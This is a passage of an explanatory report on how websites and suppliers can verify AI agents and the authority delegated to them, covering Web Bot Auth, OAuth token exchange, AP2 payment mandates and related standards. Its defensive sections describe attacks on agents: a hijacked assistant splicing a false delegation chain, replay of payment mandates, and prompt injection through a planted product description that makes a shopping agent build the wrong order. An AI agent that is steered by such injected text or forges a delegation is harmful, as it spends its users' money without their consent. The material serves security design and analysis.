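The second row describes ChatGPT's header. The path doesn't include the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, where a site might put a license number or a quantity. The signature also doesn't cover the body, which usually carries form contents. If the purchasing agent signed an order this way, an attacker could change 40 seats to 400 and the signature would still pass. In every row, the attacker can also change headers that the signature doesn't cover, such as the cookie that tells Borea which account is logged in.

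The agent can protect the request's body by adding a hash of it, called a Content-Digest, and signing the hash. Meunier and Major don't require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body worth protecting. That is reasonable for crawlers, but it leaves the contents of orders unprotected, so Borea should refuse any signed order without a digest.

An exact repeat of a request could still make Acme pay twice. A nonce prevents this only if Borea records each one and refuses it the second time, which requires all of Borea's servers to share one up-to-date record. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces and instead advises operators to let signatures expire after about a minute. OpenAI's signatures lasted an hour, still well within the draft's recommended maximum of 24 hours. Borea can also answer a request by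 demanding a new signature that includes a nonce Borea chooses. This adds a round trip but blocks copied signatures, which lack the new nonce.

A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign new requests. The draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. Sites can cache the draft's example directory for a day, so a site that fetched it just before the removal could accept the thief's signatures for another 24 hours.

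### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the covered parts of the request controls a key published by the domain in the Signature-Agent header. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request.

The first of these exclusions reflects the difficulty of tying a key to a real organization. Borea can safely assume that OpenAI controls chatgpt.com, but it has never heard of the third firm's domain. It can still recognize that domain next time, even if the operator has changed its keys, and give it more freedom if earlier orders went well. Blocking a domain is less effective, because a dishonest operator can register another one. The draft is meant only for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

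The domain may also belong to a company other than the operator. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out a browser for agents, AgentCore Browser, and its customers can turn on signing. According to Rijo, AWS signs their requests with a key for the whole service and plans to add keys for individual customers. Until it does, a site can verify that a request came through Amazon's browser but not which customer's agent sent it. This is much like the GitHub case, although a signature is harder to fake and doesn't depend on the address. Cloudflare accepts this arrangement. Its *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that end users direct and whose infrastructure or browsing platform signs its requests.

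The signature proves even less about the principal. If a thief with Dana's password told the assistant to place an order, the signature would be just as valid as if Dana had asked. Operators could give each user a separate key, but the draft discourages this because websites could use the keys to track people.

A request can carry several signatures, so the AI company could sign Dana's instruction and the third firm could add its own signature over the first. In the draft's example, a remote browser signs a request that already carries the signature of a user's agent. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded the signed request, but not that the agent authorized it to act on the agent's behalf. Proving that in the "B for A" logic required an explicit statement of delegation, which Web Bot Auth doesn't have.

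A signature helps answer one of Borea's six questions, who operates the agent. If the operator uses a separate key for each agent, the signature also helps identify the software. Borea can check it without contacting Acme. The signature doesn't show what authority the agent holds, how it got that authority or who granted it.

### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI began signing ChatGPT agent's requests on July 25, 2025, according to the bot-detection company DataDome. AWS announced a preview of signing for its browser that October, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025). AWS presented signing as a way for customers to encounter fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Developers can turn signing on or off, according to AWS's reference page *BrowserSigningConfigInput*.

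Google has been more cautious. It first published instructions for checking its signatures on May 4, 2026, according to the *Changelog* for its crawler documentation. Those instructions, *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, say that Google signs only some of its agent's requests, under the name agent.bot.goog. A site that blocked every unsigned request claiming to be from Google's agent would therefore turn away genuine ones. Rijo reports that Google advises sites to keep address and reverse DNS checks as their default.

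Meta appears to be at an earlier stage. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a DataDome researcher, noticed signatures on some requests from Meta's Muse assistant and one of Meta's crawlers from about October 12, 2026. Meta had not announced the change, and at the end of October its documentation still described only address checks. Segura saw relatively few requests with signatures and inferred that Meta was testing them.

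Most websites don't need to write their own software to check signatures, because the networks that filter their traffic can check them. Cloudflare began accepting these signatures in its program for verified bots on July 1, 2025, but operators have to register their key directory with it first. AWS said in October that Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security check its browser's signatures. OpenAI's current instructions list the same three companies and Vercel, a web-hosting company. A website that uses such a network relies on the network's report and may never check the signature itself.

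In August 2026, OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site owners, that its newer browsing agent couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments at launch. By late November, OpenAI was encouraging partner sites to let the agent's verified traffic through sign-in and checkout. Those are the points where a shop most needs to know who the customer is and what the customer approved, but the signature identifies only ChatGPT.

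Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as an "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. In November 2026, the company's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* argued that websites can no longer see the user behind such an agent. Cloudflare announced a coalition that will take proposals for identifying users to standards bodies, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). In the meantime, Cloudflare's customers can use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. This would help Borea contain abuse, but it wouldn't show that Acme had approved an order.

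## Access tokens that name both the user and the agent

OAuth can supply the permission that a signed web request lacks, as an access token the agent attaches to its requests.

Suppose for now that Dana has an account with Borea, and that the assistant will place the order itself. Borea runs an authorization server, which issues tokens, and an ordering service, which accepts them. The renewal then goes like this:

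1. The assistant sends Dana's browser to Borea's authorization server with a request for permission to renew licenses.
2. Dana logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short code.
4. The assistant authenticates itself with its own credential and trades the code for an access token.
5. It places the order with the token attached.

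*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this flow when a user delegates to an agent. In the tokens it describes, the "client_id" field identifies the agent and the "sub" (subject) field identifies the user. Borea can connect Dana with Acme through its own account records.

Ordinary OAuth can therefore identify both the user and one agent. Acme's case is harder because the assistant passes the job to another firm's agent. If it also passes on its token, Borea will record the assistant as the caller. Kasselman and colleagues warn that tools should not forward tokens in this way, since someone who stole a forwarded copy could use it elsewhere.

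### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange gives the second agent a token of its own. The specification by Jones and colleagues defines a request with two main inputs. The subject token represents the person the agent acts for, and the optional actor token identifies the party that will use the new token. Without an actor token, the request can only produce a token that lets the agent impersonate the person.

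Assume that Acme's authorization server handles the exchange and that Borea accepts its signature. The assistant might receive a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.borea.example",
  "exp": 1796490000,
  "scope": "license.renew",
  "sub": "dana@acme.example",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.ai-company.example" }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. "Scope" lists the permitted actions, and "act" identifies the actor. When the assistant brings in the purchasing agent, a second exchange changes only the last field:

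```json
{
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing.third-firm.example",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant.ai-company.example" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested deeper. The structure resembles "the purchasing agent for (the assistant for Dana)" in the logic of Lampson and colleagues, but the evidence is different because Acme's server signs the whole token and neither agent signs anything. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the field records who the actors were but not the limits that applied at each hop, so Borea cannot verify the narrowing.

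Jones and colleagues require Borea to base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so Borea cannot use its trust in an earlier assistant as a reason to accept the order. It also cannot refuse the order because it distrusts an earlier assistant, although a cautious supplier might want to.

The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Acme revokes the assistant's token, the purchasing agent's token stays valid until it expires, unless Acme's server has an extra mechanism for revoking that token too.

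### Splicing a false chain

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 analysis written for the IETF's OAuth working group, describes how a dishonest agent could obtain a signed record of a delegation that never happened. The server validates the subject token and the actor token separately, and RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same job.

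Suppose an attacker takes over the assistant, which holds a genuine token for Dana. From a log that several agents share, the attacker copies the credential of a reporting agent that works for Corvo. The attack then takes three steps:

1. The assistant submits Dana's token as the subject and the reporting agent's credential as the actor.
2. Acme's server finds that both are valid.
3. It issues a token for the reporting agent acting for Dana, with the assistant as the earlier actor.

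The false entry is the current actor, which Borea has to consider, so the "informational only" rule doesn't help. In the "B for A" logic, the reporting agent would have had to accept the role. In token exchange, holding that agent's credential takes the place of its acceptance.

The analysis rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the chain for authorization or audit. That seems too strong for authorization in general. The hijacked assistant could already act for Dana, so the splice adds to its power only if Borea gives the reporting agent rights that the assistant lacks. If the reporting agent willingly supplied its credential, the result is also hard to distinguish from a real delegation that Acme's server failed to restrict. The harm to records is clearer, since Borea's log would attribute the order to an agent that had no part in it. The analysis is based on the text of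 the specification, was done with help from two AI systems, and reports no attack on a running server. The closest real example it gives is a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer they came from.

Even without an attacker, a careless server can drop an earlier actor from the record during an exchange. The new token still has a valid signature, but Borea sees a shorter chain. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft that would add signed evidence for each hop, notes that relying parties otherwise depend on the latest issuer to have preserved the chain.

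Acme already has a partial defense. Its server can use a field called "may_act" in Dana's token to list who may act for Dana, then refuse the reporting agent if it isn't listed. But the field is optional and restricts only the actor's identity, so the stolen credential would still work if the reporting agent were listed for some other task. Liu and colleagues propose a separate list of delegations that can include the limits at each hop. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the path, which differ partly in how much of it they disclose.

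### From Acme's authorization server to Borea's

These examples let Borea's ordering service accept tokens straight from Acme. In practice each company has its own authorization server, and its services accept tokens only from that server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to get from one server to the other. Say that the purchasing agent holds a token from Acme's server that names Dana:

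1. The agent finds the address of Borea's authorization server, either in a file that Borea publishes or in its own settings.
2. It sends its token to Acme's server and asks for a grant addressed to Borea's server.
3. Acme's server applies its own policy and returns the grant, a short signed statement about Dana.
4. The agent presents the grant to Borea's authorization server.
5. Borea's server verifies Acme's signature, works out which user the grant refers to, and issues an access token.
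6. The agent places the order with that token.

Borea must already trust Acme's public key and Acme's right to issue grants. It must also be able to identify Dana, because the draft requires it to refuse a grant whose subject it doesn't recognize. The two companies must also agree on what the permissions mean, since the draft doesn't define a format for them. Borea doesn't necessarily need an earlier relationship with the third firm, so the draft suits a regular customer that hires an unfamiliar agent. A supplier that has never heard of Acme would have to establish trust first.

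Acme's server has to check that the agent isn't asking for more than its original token allowed. Borea never sees that token, so it relies on Acme to make this check. The server can also remove information that Borea doesn't need, such as Acme's highest acceptable price, but then Borea can't enforce that limit.

The chain of actors may not reach the access token. The draft's example grant identifies the user and both servers but no agent. Acme's server could add the actors to the grant, and Borea's server could copy them into the access token, but the draft doesn't require either step.

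The grant is a bearer token, so a thief could present it before the agent does. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest short lifetimes, single use, or making the agent authenticate itself to Borea's server. They also recommend addressing each grant to only one server. Otherwise Borea could present the grants it receives to other suppliers.

Borea never has to call Acme, but the agent must request each new grant from Acme, which can refuse. Suppose a grant lasts G seconds and an access token lasts T seconds. If Acme withdraws permission just after issuing a grant, the agent can still redeem that grant just before it expires and keep access for up to G + T seconds. Both last 60 seconds in the draft's examples, so access could continue for up to two minutes. The draft advises Borea's server not to issue refresh tokens, because the agent could use them to obtain new access tokens after Dana had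 lost access.

### Using a shared login provider

Many companies already have the necessary trust because of single sign-on. Their employees log in to outside applications through the employer's identity provider, and the applications rely on that provider to identify them. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend the arrangement to access between applications, a pattern called Cross App Access. For Acme, it has four steps:

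1. Dana signs in to the assistant through Acme's identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of Dana's identity.
2. The assistant exchanges this statement for a grant addressed to Borea's authorization server.
3. It authenticates itself to Borea's server and exchanges the grant for an access token.
4. It places the order.

Beforehand, the assistant and Borea must each accept logins from Acme's identity provider, and the assistant must have its own registration with Borea. The identity provider also needs to know Borea's identifier for the assistant, because the grant includes it. If every application used a web address as its identifier, the provider would not have to keep a record of Borea's identifier for the assistant.

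Dana doesn't approve anything at Borea. Acme's identity provider decides whether the assistant may have access, and Borea's server may narrow or refuse the request. Acme's administrators control the identity provider's decision, which fits Acme's role as the principal. The grant is good evidence that Acme lets the assistant use Borea on Dana's behalf, but weaker evidence that Dana wanted this particular order.

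The purchasing agent fits less well, because the third firm has no registration with Borea. The draft lets a request include an actor token but leaves future extensions to define how to process it. Parecki and colleagues warn extension writers that an agent could combine a valid subject token with an unrelated actor token to overstate the actor's authority, which is essentially the splicing problem.

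Revocation can also take much longer than in the previous draft's examples. The sample grant lasts 1,000 seconds and the sample access token lasts 86,400, so access could continue for a little over 24 hours after Acme withdrew it. These values are only examples, and Borea could choose a much shorter token lifetime.

### Combining workload identity, OAuth and transaction tokens

Each of these exchanges works better if the agent can prove its identity. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) and combine existing standards instead of inventing a protocol.

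When the purchasing agent starts, the third firm's platform checks what software is running and where. It then issues a short-lived credential that ties a key to a name such as spiffe://third-firm.example/purchasing. SPIFFE is a widely deployed naming scheme for workloads, and the IETF's WIMSE working group is developing a more general version. The agent can prove it holds the key when it opens an encrypted connection. If intermediaries decrypt the traffic, the agent can sign each request instead. WIMSE's signing method covers a digest of the request body, which Web Bot Auth leaves optional, so it would protect the number of seats in an order.

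An OAuth access token then adds Dana's identity, naming the agent as client and Dana as subject. To reach Borea, the agent uses identity chaining or the identity assertion grant. The workload name alone would mean little to Borea, which has no reason to accept the third firm's authority over names.

Transaction tokens protect the order after it arrives. Borea's ordering service may call separate programs for billing and for license keys. If it gave the access token to all of them, a thief who found the token in one program's log could place different orders. Borea can instead exchange the access token, when the order arrives, for a transaction token that fixes the order's details and works only for that order. Transaction tokens stay inside one company because they contain internal information. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a further draft that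 lets a company exchange a transaction token for a grant to a partner, with the internal details removed.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any credentials, so that a planted instruction cannot make it reveal them. They don't specify how software should turn a request such as "renew the seats we use" into a list of permissions. A mistake in that step would produce a valid token with the wrong permissions.

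They also require the authorization server to obtain the approval, for instance through a notification on Dana's phone. A confirmation box in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization. DeCock describes an early draft in which Borea's service would start this process by rejecting the order and returning a signed description of what needs approval. An authorization server would find the right approver and issue a token for exactly that operation, and the agent would try again. This covers part of Reece's requirement for human approval. But Borea decides when to ask, and it may not know that Acme wants a person to approve anything above $10,000.

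The combination adds revocation notices between systems. If Acme ended a session, it could notify subscribers, which should then cut off access without waiting for the token to expire. Borea would have to subscribe in advance.

### A chain that Borea can check offline

In all these OAuth schemes, Borea depends on a server for the history of the delegation. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each party signs its own step. Its chained form uses Biscuit tokens but gives the parties stable names. For Acme's order, the token would grow as follows:

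- Acme signs a first block that sets the permitted actions, a budget, a maximum number of hops and an expiry time.
- The assistant adds and signs a block that names itself and the purchasing agent, gives the purpose, and narrows the permission.
- After the order, the purchasing agent may add a block with the cost and a hash of the result.

Borea checks every signature and rejects the token if any block grants broader permissions than the one before it. An agent's name can be a web address that leads to a file containing its key or, for a short-lived agent, the key itself. Borea doesn't need an agreement with Acme about tokens, but it still has to connect the key with its customer.

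The file is signed with the agent's own key. Prakash says this reveals tampering even if an attacker controls the website, but that is true only if Borea already knows the right key. Otherwise the attacker can publish a new key and sign a new file with it.

Prakash built versions in two programming languages, Rust and Python, and reports these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a single-hop token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
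| Checking a chain five delegations deep | Less than 1 ms |
| Size of each delegation block | 340–380 bytes |
| Time added to a tool call over HTTP | 0.22 ms |
| Time added to a job by several agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms, or 0.086% of the total |
| Attack attempts rejected | All 600, in six categories |

The fifth result implies a job of about 2.7 seconds, so the time needed to check a chain is not a serious objection. In the attack tests, only the chained design stopped attempts to exceed the hop limit and evade the audit record. These results are weaker evidence because Prakash designed both the protocol and the tests. They show that the software enforces its own rules, but they show little about what an independent attacker would find.

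The nested actors form a record of the original chain, though Borea has to trust the issuer for its accuracy. Prakash's further claim that token exchange leaves no such record overlooks these actors.

The schemes compare as follows on the properties that matter most to Borea:

| Scheme | Link to Acme as principal | Narrowing | Calls | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Dana's name and the issuer's signature | Issuer's policy | Agent calls the issuer for a new token | Need not reach tokens already exchanged |
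| Identity chaining | Acme's signature on the grant | Acme's server checks it | Agent calls both authorization servers | Acme refuses new grants, and old tokens run out |
| Identity assertion grant | Signature of Acme's identity provider | Provider and Borea's server can each narrow | Agent calls both | The same |
| Workload identity with OAuth | Depends on the cross-domain grant | Depends on the grant, with a further limit inside each company | Agent calls both, and renews its own credential | Short lifetimes, plus notices to subscribers |
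| Agent Identity Protocol | Acme's signature on the first block | Borea checks each hop | None to Acme once Borea has the keys | Expiry, since an offline check misses later withdrawals |

Acme and Borea could start with identity chaining if they already exchange keys. Borea would lose only the ability to check the earlier hops itself. The Agent Identity Protocol requires less preparation between organizations with no existing relationship, but both operators would have to adopt it before Borea could receive a usable token.

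### Standing at the IETF

Token exchange has been a proposed standard since January 2020. DeCock reports that the IETF's steering group approved the identity chaining specification by Schwenkschuster and colleagues in the summer of 2026, and by August 21 it was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication. The identity assertion grant is a working-group draft. The document by Kasselman and colleagues and the proposals for verifiable chains are individual submissions. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group alone.

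Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where they discussed a basic ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers. These identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the purchasing agent starts a second copy of itself for part of the job, Borea may need to know whether both copies share one identity.

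The same meeting included a session on recording what agents do and for whom. Kühlewind (2026) had requested it in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, as a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to gauge interest in new work. The IETF declined the first request on July 6, but a session under that name went ahead in November. Flanagan mentions no decision to form a working group.

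The draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes records from which an auditor could reconstruct the whole path from a user's intent to the final action, including each delegation. Kühlewind and a fellow proposer told the OAuth group that this would probably depend on the group's work on delegation, much of which is still in draft. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one hop uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. If an agent reached Borea through Dana's saved login, for example, that hop would leave no delegation token for an auditor to examine.

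## Tying a signed claim to a real person or company

Every delegation chain starts with a key, and until now Borea has known whose key it was. Suppose an order arrives from Northgate, a company Borea has never sold to. Every signature is valid, but the signatures prove only that whoever controls northgate.example authorized the order. Borea doesn't know whether Northgate is a registered company, whether it can pay, or whom to sue if it doesn't.

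Tying the key to a real company therefore requires someone Borea already trusts to vouch for that company. The parties that could do this differ in what they check, what they charge, and what they owe Borea if they make a mistake.

### Who can vouch for a key

The two least familiar options are the verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) and the government digital wallet. A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code that companies obtain mainly for financial reporting, and the vLEI is its verifiable form, a signed credential. GLEIF, a foundation set up by international financial regulators, accredits the issuers, which check the company and its representatives. The company can then issue its staff credentials that state their roles. A government digital wallet is a phone app that holds identity credentials from the state. EU law requires every member state to offer one.

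| Evidence | Who vouches, and for what | Cost | If the evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | The registrar, for control of the name | Often $10 to $20 a year | Borea bears the loss |
| Account at a known provider | The provider, for whoever can log in | Often free to the user, but Borea must assess each provider | Borea bears the loss unless a contract with the provider shifts it |
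| Bank account or card | The bank, for a customer whose identity the law obliges it to check | Fees on payments | Card rules divide losses between banks and merchants |
| vLEI | An accredited issuer, for the company's legal existence and its representatives | Recurring fees for the company | Depends on the issuer's terms |
| Government wallet | The state, for a person's legal identity | Free to individuals, but Borea needs software to accept it | The issuer may answer for its own negligence, but not for an unpaid bill |

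The right choice depends on what could go wrong. If Northgate pays for a small license by card in advance, Borea hardly needs to know who Northgate is. For a three-year contract on credit, Borea would need Northgate's legal identity because it might have to take the company to court. A personal wallet wouldn't provide that, since it identifies only the employee. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that WE BUILD, a European wallet project, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, nevertheless see the EU's wallets as a foundation for trust in agents.

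### What the user signs in Google's payment protocol

Payments are the most developed case, partly because banks have already identified their customers and card networks have dispute rules. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026.

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent assembles the order, the merchant sells the goods, a credential provider supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The "trusted surface" is a screen that shows the user what they are about to approve. A language model may handle communication for any role except the trusted surface. Every check must run in ordinary, predictable code.

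The user's signed authorization is called a mandate, and there are two. The Checkout Mandate tells the merchant what the user agreed to buy, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment. Suppose Dana pays with a company card and the assistant places the order itself:

1. The assistant settles the order with Borea, say 40 seats for $4,800.
2. Borea signs the checkout, a file that lists the items and the total.
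3. The assistant's software hashes the signed checkout and puts the same hash in both mandates. The Payment Mandate also gives the payee, the amount and the card.
4. The trusted surface shows Dana the contents. Dana approves, and the trusted surface has the mandates signed.
5. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The assistant sends Borea the token and the Checkout Mandate. Borea checks the mandate and asks its processor to take the payment.
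7. Borea and the processor return signed receipts.

If someone changes 40 seats to 400 after step 3, the checkout's hash no longer matches the one in the mandates. The shared hash also stops a thief from attaching Dana's payment approval to a different order.

| Who checks | What it receives | What it must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Borea | Checkout Mandate | The signature is valid, the hash matches Borea's latest checkout, and the order meets any limits Dana set |
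| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | Payment Mandate | The signature is valid and the payment meets any limits |
| Payment processor | Payment token | The token is for this checkout |

An agent could try to avoid these checks by leaving out the mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which covers using AP2 within that wider shopping protocol, prevents this. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, the merchant must sign its checkouts and refuse to complete an order that lacks a Checkout Mandate.

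Step 4 does not specify whose key signs for Dana. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two models. In the first, an outside issuer gives Dana a credential, and Borea trusts that issuer to ensure the trusted surface obtains Dana's consent. The worked example uses a card credential that reveals only the card's last four digits, the card network and a credential number. Borea would learn that the holder of a certain card had approved 40 seats, but not Dana's name.

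In the second model, the AI company signs with its own key after asking Dana. This needs no credential, but Borea must decide for each AI company whether to trust it. If Dana later denies approving the order, Borea's evidence is essentially the AI company's word. The AI company must also keep the signing key where its agent can't use it without the trusted surface.

### Buying while the user is away

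If Dana wants the assistant to buy later without another approval, Dana signs "open" mandates, which contain limits and the assistant's public key. When the assistant finds an order that fits, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. Borea and the credential provider check that the final mandates stay within the limits. They must reject any mandate containing a limit they don't recognize, and Reece wants the same rule for approval conditions.

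AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on, among other things, the merchants, items, amount, payment date and number of payments. These limits suit consumer purchases better than Dana's renewal. The item limit fixes an exact quantity, so it can't express "up to 40 seats", although Dana could cap the price or somebody could define a new kind of limit. The documentation is also inconsistent about amounts. It specifies the amount limit in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which one program might read as about a dollar and another as about a hundred.

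If a budget covers several purchases, someone has to keep a running total. A credential provider can do this because it sees every payment made with its card.

AP2 doesn't yet cover a handover from one shopping agent to another. The third firm's purchasing agent couldn't use an open mandate that names the assistant's key, so Dana would have to approve another mandate.

The protocol also leaves the rules on who pays for a mistake to the card networks, but it gives them mandates and receipts to use as evidence.

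### Paying twice with one mandate

A genuine mandate can still be used to pay for something twice. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) reports two gaps in the first version of AP2.

The first problem is repeated use of the same mandate. An agent that gets no reply often resends its request, and several copies of an agent may work on the same job. If the receiving server checks only the signature and the expiry time, it accepts the mandate every time until it expires. An attacker who copies a mandate from a log can reuse it in the same way.

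The second gap is that someone can use a mandate with a merchant or for a task it wasn't intended for, particularly where merchants share a payment processor. The signature remains valid because the mandate is unchanged.

Lan and colleagues propose a gateway that checks each mandate before the merchant acts on it. The mandate contains a signed hash of its intended context:

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

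SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins items together. The gateway recomputes the hash from the request it received and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. It then looks up and records the mandate's nonce in a single operation. If these were separate steps, two copies of a request arriving together could both pass the lookup before the gateway recorded the nonce.

The researchers simulated three attacks against four versions of the gateway:

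| Checks in use | Repeat in the same context | Reuse in another context | Redirected request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| With single-use nonces | Stopped | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the context hash | Accepted | Stopped | Stopped |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The basic version stopped 0% of the attacks and the full version 100%, with no false alarms. The basic version lacked exactly the checks needed to stop these attacks, which makes the scores less impressive. The more useful finding is that neither check can replace the other.

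The gateway was also fast, taking about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. Checking the signature took roughly two-thirds of that time. The researchers put the memory for nonces at about 12 megabytes, even when the gateway kept each nonce for 300 seconds. But their test lasted only 10 seconds, so the gateway could collect at most 100,000 nonces. At the same rate, the 60-second window they suggest would hold 600,000 nonces and need about 72 megabytes, which is still a small amount of memory for a payment company.

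Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses part of the problem. Its sample final mandates name their intended recipient and carry a nonce, and the merchant must compare the hash with its latest checkout. The remaining weakness is in open mandates. After using one, the shopping agent must wait for a signed rejection before trying it on another order. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. Preventing reuse therefore depends heavily on the shopping agent's software, even though the documentation treats agents as potential attackers. It would be safer to require the parties that release the money to refuse overlapping mandates.

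In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analyzed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, which still included replay. They found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own test system. They rated eight threats as high risk and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

One of these is to mislead the agent before anyone signs. A planted product description could lead the assistant to build the wrong order, which Dana then approves or an open mandate already permits. Aviv and colleagues scored this at 7.2 out of 10, and replay at 6.3 with one shopping agent or 6.7 with several. The ranking depends on their method, which averages a conventional severity score with a score for features specific to agents. On conventional severity alone, replay scored higher, at 8.9 against 8.3.

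Single-use mandates don't stop prompt injection, which *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested against the first version of AP2. According to AP2's documentation, nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and the protocol relies on the user's limits to cap the damage.

### Visa, Mastercard and the standards bodies

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from unknown bots. It builds on Web Bot Auth. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests, and the merchant checks the signature with a key that Visa lists. The merchant can then rely on Visa's approval instead of judging an unfamiliar domain. The agent can also send signed details that help the merchant recognize the customer.

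Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, Mastercard developed the framework with Google, and it is compatible with AP2 and lets users authorize and control what agents do for them. Visa's signature mainly helps a merchant decide whether to deal with the agent, while Mastercard's framework concerns the user's permission, so a merchant could reasonably want both. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payments firm Ant International are working to make their protocols interoperable.

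Standards work is still at an early stage. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on authentication for agents and separate work on agent payments, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the first group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Alliance's payments group. Large companies therefore have considerable influence over rules that will govern their own products. Nawrocki (2026) notes that donating AP2 to the Alliance also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

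As of September, the main tasks still had to be done, according to FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). These tasks included letting merchants verify that an agent acts for an authenticated person and letting that person withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has released for comment a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let the parties to a payment find out what the consumer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The parties don't routinely exchange this information today.

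### Authority to act for a company

These payment schemes mostly concern people spending their own money. Dana is spending Acme's, and proof that Dana works there doesn't show that Dana may spend it. Most employees can't commit their employer to a contract. At least in common-law countries, a court may still hold Acme to the order if Acme has led Borea to believe that Dana may place orders, for instance by paying for earlier ones. A new supplier has no earlier orders to rely on.

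*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate records for identity and authority, because the two change at different times. If Acme halves Dana's spending limit, Dana is still the same person in the same job. Acme's authority record would state who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and dates, and whether a second person must agree. Each change creates a new version, so an auditor can later find out what Dana was allowed to do on the day of an order.

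With invented amounts, Acme's renewal might go like this:

1. Acme's record allows Dana to approve software purchases of up to $20,000.
2. Dana authorizes the agent to renew Borea's license for up to $5,000. A new entry names Dana, the agent, the limits and the version of Acme's record that allowed the grant.
3. The agent proposes a payment of $4,800. The system hashes the exact transaction, including the payer, payee and amount.
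4. The system checks Dana's current authority and reserves $4,800 of the available budget, so that two simultaneous orders can't spend the same money.
5. It issues a credential for that transaction alone, which works only with the agent's key. The payment system uses up the credential when it makes the payment.

The last two steps guard against the failures Lan and colleagues found, and the reservation also protects a budget from several different orders placed at once. If the agent proposes a new payee, a changed bank account or a larger amount, a person with independent authority must approve that exact transaction. The approval doesn't widen the agent's standing permission.

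The record of a grant doesn't prove that the grant is still in force. Blackburn and colleagues would use the transaction's risk to decide whether a recent signed copy of the grant's status is enough or somebody has to check the live record.

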